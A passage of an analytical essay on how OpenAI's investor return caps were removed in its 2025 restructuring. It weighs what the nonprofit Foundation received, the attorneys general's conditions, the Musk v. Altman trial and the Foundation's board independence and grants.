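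It is also unclear whether money drove the staff. The pending sale makes a financial motive plausible, but employees who wanted the money and employees who wanted Altman back were asking for the same thing. Some may have been loyal to Altman, believed he was the best person to carry out the mission, or wanted to keep working with their colleagues. The board had also explained itself badly. Nadella said he could not get a straight answer from it, and employees who knew no more than he did had little reason to trust its judgment. An employee with no units could have signed the threat for any of these reasons.

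Microsoft's next actions make its motives a little clearer. Altman and other insiders asked Nadella for his views on new directors. GeekWire reports that he opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and the investor Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott's view of Greene as a candidate, in a text thread that GeekWire later saw unredacted, was a "strong, strong no". Nadella said that the board was free to ignore this advice. His objections concerned Microsoft's position against Google and Amazon, which would have mattered to him whatever the cap on Microsoft's return.

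## How the caps were removed in 2025 and what the nonprofit received

Investors started pressing OpenAI to become a more typical company after the board crisis of November 2023, as Piper noted in October 2024 in *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*. They gained strong leverage that month, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that they could reportedly demand back if the company did not restructure within two years. A later round, led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had a deadline at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*. Across the two rounds, investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

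The investors did not want a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive for reasons unrelated to profit, and they reportedly objected to the cap on their returns. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have addressed both objections. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary stock, and it would give the nonprofit a large block of shares in exchange for independence from it.

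In April 2025, former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and the other signatories of *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, to stop this plan. According to Obsolete's summary, the signatories argued that no sale price could make up for losing control of a company that might build AGI.

On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control but still planned to remove the caps. Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

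### Altman's reason for ending the caps

Altman said the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did in a world with many great AGI companies.

This argument has some merit. In 2019 Altman worried about one group of investors owning nearly all future value, which is unlikely if several companies build AGI and compete on price. But the public is not obviously better off if ten groups of investors own what one would have owned, because none of them owes the public the surplus.

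Obsolete makes a different objection. If OpenAI no longer expected trillions in profit, its investors would never reach their caps and would have no reason to fight them. Their reported insistence on removing the caps suggests that they saw a real chance of reaching them. This argument is good but not conclusive, because investors might also dislike a cap they will probably never reach if it makes their stake harder to price and resell.

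The caps could also have taken effect without one company dominating AGI. Under the 2023 terms that came out in the Musk trial, the nonprofit's surplus began once OpenAI had paid out $275 billion. Investors already valued the company at $300 billion in 2025. Money raised after 2023 would have increased the threshold, but OpenAI could plausibly have passed it as one of several very successful technology companies.

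### What changed hands

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation's stock was worth about $130 billion. This stake was about 26% of the company, which implies a total value of about $500 billion.

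| Holder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | Control, and everything above the caps | Control, about 26% of the stock, and rights to more shares |
| Microsoft | Returns up to a ceiling | About 27% of the stock, with no ceiling |
| Staff and other investors | Returns up to their own caps | About 47% of the stock, with no caps |

Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, more than the $92 billion ceiling in its 2023 agreement. Microsoft could not turn the whole stake into cash at once, and the old ceiling was due to rise. But Microsoft now gains from every increase in OpenAI's share price. If OpenAI is valued at $1 trillion, a 27% stake will be worth $270 billion.

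The Foundation will receive additional stock if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion or more. This stock would replace some of the profit above the caps that the Foundation lost. OpenAI called the extra stock significant but did not say how much there would be, so outsiders cannot work out how much of that profit it would replace.

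The directors of a PBC have wide discretion over how much weight to give its public benefit against shareholders' interests. A PBC does not limit dividends, the share price or what anyone may earn by selling stock, and it owes no surplus to a charity. Axios pointed out that investors already knew the form from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and that the lack of a limit on returns was crucial to them. The ordinary duties of a PBC's directors are weaker than the agreements OpenAI's 2019 investors had signed, which put the charter ahead of their returns.

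### What the attorneys general required

The two states restored some of that priority through conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the Foundation would have sole power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Foundation still has a safety and security committee, which can stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, although he may attend the company's board meetings. Delaware also required that, within a year, the Foundation have a second director who is not on the company's board.

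California negotiated a separate memorandum. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission. The attorney general may hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense, and a committee of the Foundation's board must meet the attorney general's office twice a year. OpenAI also agreed to stay in California. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta said these concessions would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI prioritises safety.

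These conditions govern who controls the company and what its directors may consider, and they are fairly strong on both, but none of them limits returns. A committee that can halt a release without weighing the cost has, on paper, a more direct influence on safety than any return cap. But much depends on what counts as a safety decision. Bracy (2026) reports in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that OpenAI's articles of incorporation leave the term undefined, and that California has confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company. She wrote the commentary with Orson Aguilar for a coalition critical of OpenAI.

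### The price of the residual claim

A charity may sell what it owns, but it must get a fair price. Piper's 2024 article listed three assets that OpenAI's nonprofit would be selling under the plan then taking shape: its intellectual property, its control of the for-profit company, and its residual claim. Control alone often adds about 40% to the value of shares. Estimates of what the nonprofit should receive ranged from $37 billion to $80 billion. The lower figure came from a report that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the company, and some experts suspected that this figure covered only the assets that are easy to measure.

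The residual claim is the hardest of the three to value because it pays nothing if OpenAI does moderately well and an enormous sum if OpenAI transforms the economy. The AI analyst Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Piper quotes, argued that OpenAI's value lay mostly in such extreme outcomes and that most future profits would therefore go to the nonprofit. He thought a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with a majority of the shares. After the restructuring, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, similarly argued that in accepting 26% the public had given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars it was already entitled to.

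A simplified calculation gives a sense of the stakes. Suppose that OpenAI will distribute $500 billion on average, matching its value in October 2025. It might distribute exactly that sum. Or it might have a 15-in-16 chance of distributing $200 billion and a 1-in-16 chance of distributing $5 trillion, which comes to the same average:

**(15 × $200 billion + 1 × $5,000 billion) / 16 = $500 billion**

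The table compares the Foundation's stock with the old claim under two assumptions, because it is unclear how many holders' caps were going to rise by 20% a year. The surplus would begin at $275 billion if none rose, and at about $1.7 trillion if they all rose for ten years and OpenAI paid nothing out during that time.

| Average received by the nonprofit | Exactly $500 billion | A small chance of $5 trillion |
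|---|---|---|
| 26% of the stock | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| Everything above $275 billion | $225 billion | $295 billion |
| Everything above $1.7 trillion | nothing | $206 billion |

The nonprofit's old claim is worth more than the stock in three of the four comparisons. The stock is worth more only if the caps keep rising and OpenAI becomes very large, but not astronomically large.

The calculation leaves out several things that favour the stock. Investors who joined after 2023 would have had to be paid before the surplus began. The nonprofit would also have collected last, perhaps decades from now, whereas it can sell stock much sooner. The calculation also omits the nonprofit's rights to further shares. However, a fixed number of shares can be diluted, and later rounds had reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22.5% by late 2026. On balance, 26% looks low in exchange for the residual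 claim unless most of the caps were rising, but how low depends on contract terms that OpenAI has not published and on the odds of an outcome that nobody can estimate well.

OpenAI's main defence is that it needed conventional investors, and that a smaller share of a much bigger company can be worth more. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* illustrates this with invented figures. In its example, awkward governance keeps a company's value at $30 billion when it could be worth $100 billion. A buyer offers the nonprofit 40% of the shares in the company once that governance is removed. The nonprofit exchanges a $30 billion asset for $40 billion in stock, and the other shareholders also gain.

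The argument works if the old structure was holding OpenAI back, but it works less well for the caps. Removing a cap makes an investor's stake more valuable partly by transferring money from the nonprofit, and that part of the increase is not new wealth.

Critics also asked why OpenAI's need for new money should benefit existing investors. OpenAI could in principle have sold uncapped stock to new investors and kept the old caps, but in practice it needed the existing investors' consent. Microsoft had approval rights over changes to the structure, and others could reclaim billions if OpenAI missed its deadlines. Obsolete predicted in May 2025 that investors would give up their right to repayment in return for uncapped stock. OpenAI may therefore have lifted the old caps to get their agreement. That would explain the decision, but it would not show that the nonprofit was fairly compensated.

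Piper declined to call the conversion a bait and switch in 2024. After speaking to OpenAI's leaders over six years, she thought they had sincerely believed in the capped structure but had failed to foresee how weak it would be once staff and investors had fortunes at stake. She also thought a rich foundation might do more good than a board with "power on paper and none in practice". She cited Mastercard as a precedent. It began as a nonprofit collaboration among banks, and its conversion created a foundation worth $47 billion when she wrote.

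Piper said she would change her mind and consider the charge fair if the nonprofit was pushed aside with a quarter of the company when careful estimates gave it a majority of the value. The nonprofit did end up with about a quarter. But she was writing about the 2024 proposal, in which it would also have sold control, and in the final deal it kept control. It received roughly the percentage proposed in 2024 and gave up less for it, though it lost most of the claim on returns above the cap that it was promised in 2019.

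### Musk v. Altman

The cap came up again when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk testified that he had not considered Microsoft's capped investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021 breaches of OpenAI's charitable purpose, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then questioned him about earlier testimony that OpenAI kept to its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," and added that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was really a for-profit (Ortutay 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

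Musk's distinction is reasonable, since a cap that never binds leaves investors with an ordinary stake. It also helped his case, because OpenAI argued that he had sued too late, and the distinction let him describe the early capped investments as harmless and place the breach in 2023. His lawyer told the jury in closing that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the mission when they removed the caps.

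The jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the deadline. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The court therefore did not decide how high a cap can go before a charity's subsidiary becomes an ordinary business, or whether removing the caps wronged the charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

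### The Foundation's fortune and its board

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In May 2026 one of OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the Foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets. Altman testified that he did not believe he could have got much more than that into a nonprofit any other way.

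The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. Nearly all of this went to 208 American nonprofits whose work includes AI literacy, technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

One year of grants is a poor guide to what the Foundation will eventually do, especially as it had held its stock for only two months. Most of its wealth is in shares of a private company, which it can't easily spend. By March 2026 it was planning $1 billion in donations and hiring a new director, according to Fortune (2026). The donations would be a large increase, though still less than 1% of its holdings.

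People also disagree about whether the Foundation is independent enough to use its money and powers well. When OpenAI announced the revised plan in May 2025, Bret Taylor told reporters that the same people would at first sit on both boards. The Foundation's eight directors include Altman, and OpenAI names only Kolter as serving exclusively on the Foundation's board. If the other seven also run the company, they are largely supervising themselves. Aguilar asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Axios thought the Foundation could in theory dismiss Altman again but was very unlikely to, because he now had much tighter control over its board.

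Some overlap between the two boards can be defended. Piper concluded from the 2023 crisis that outside directors had too little access to the company to steer it. Directors who sit on both boards should at least know what is going on. Kolter, who can attend the company's board meetings but not vote, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not prioritised profit over safety. He is well placed to know, but he testified for the defence and chairs the committee responsible for preventing OpenAI from putting profit before safety.

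Even a fully independent board would face a conflict of interest, which the Foundation's new stock has made worse. If the safety committee halted a release and OpenAI's share price fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion at its year-end valuation. The committee must ignore that loss, but the directors who choose its members also want money for the Foundation's charitable work. The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling stock. Its power over the company's board comes from a special Class N share, so, as Bracy notes, it could sell its whole financial stake and still appoint the directors.
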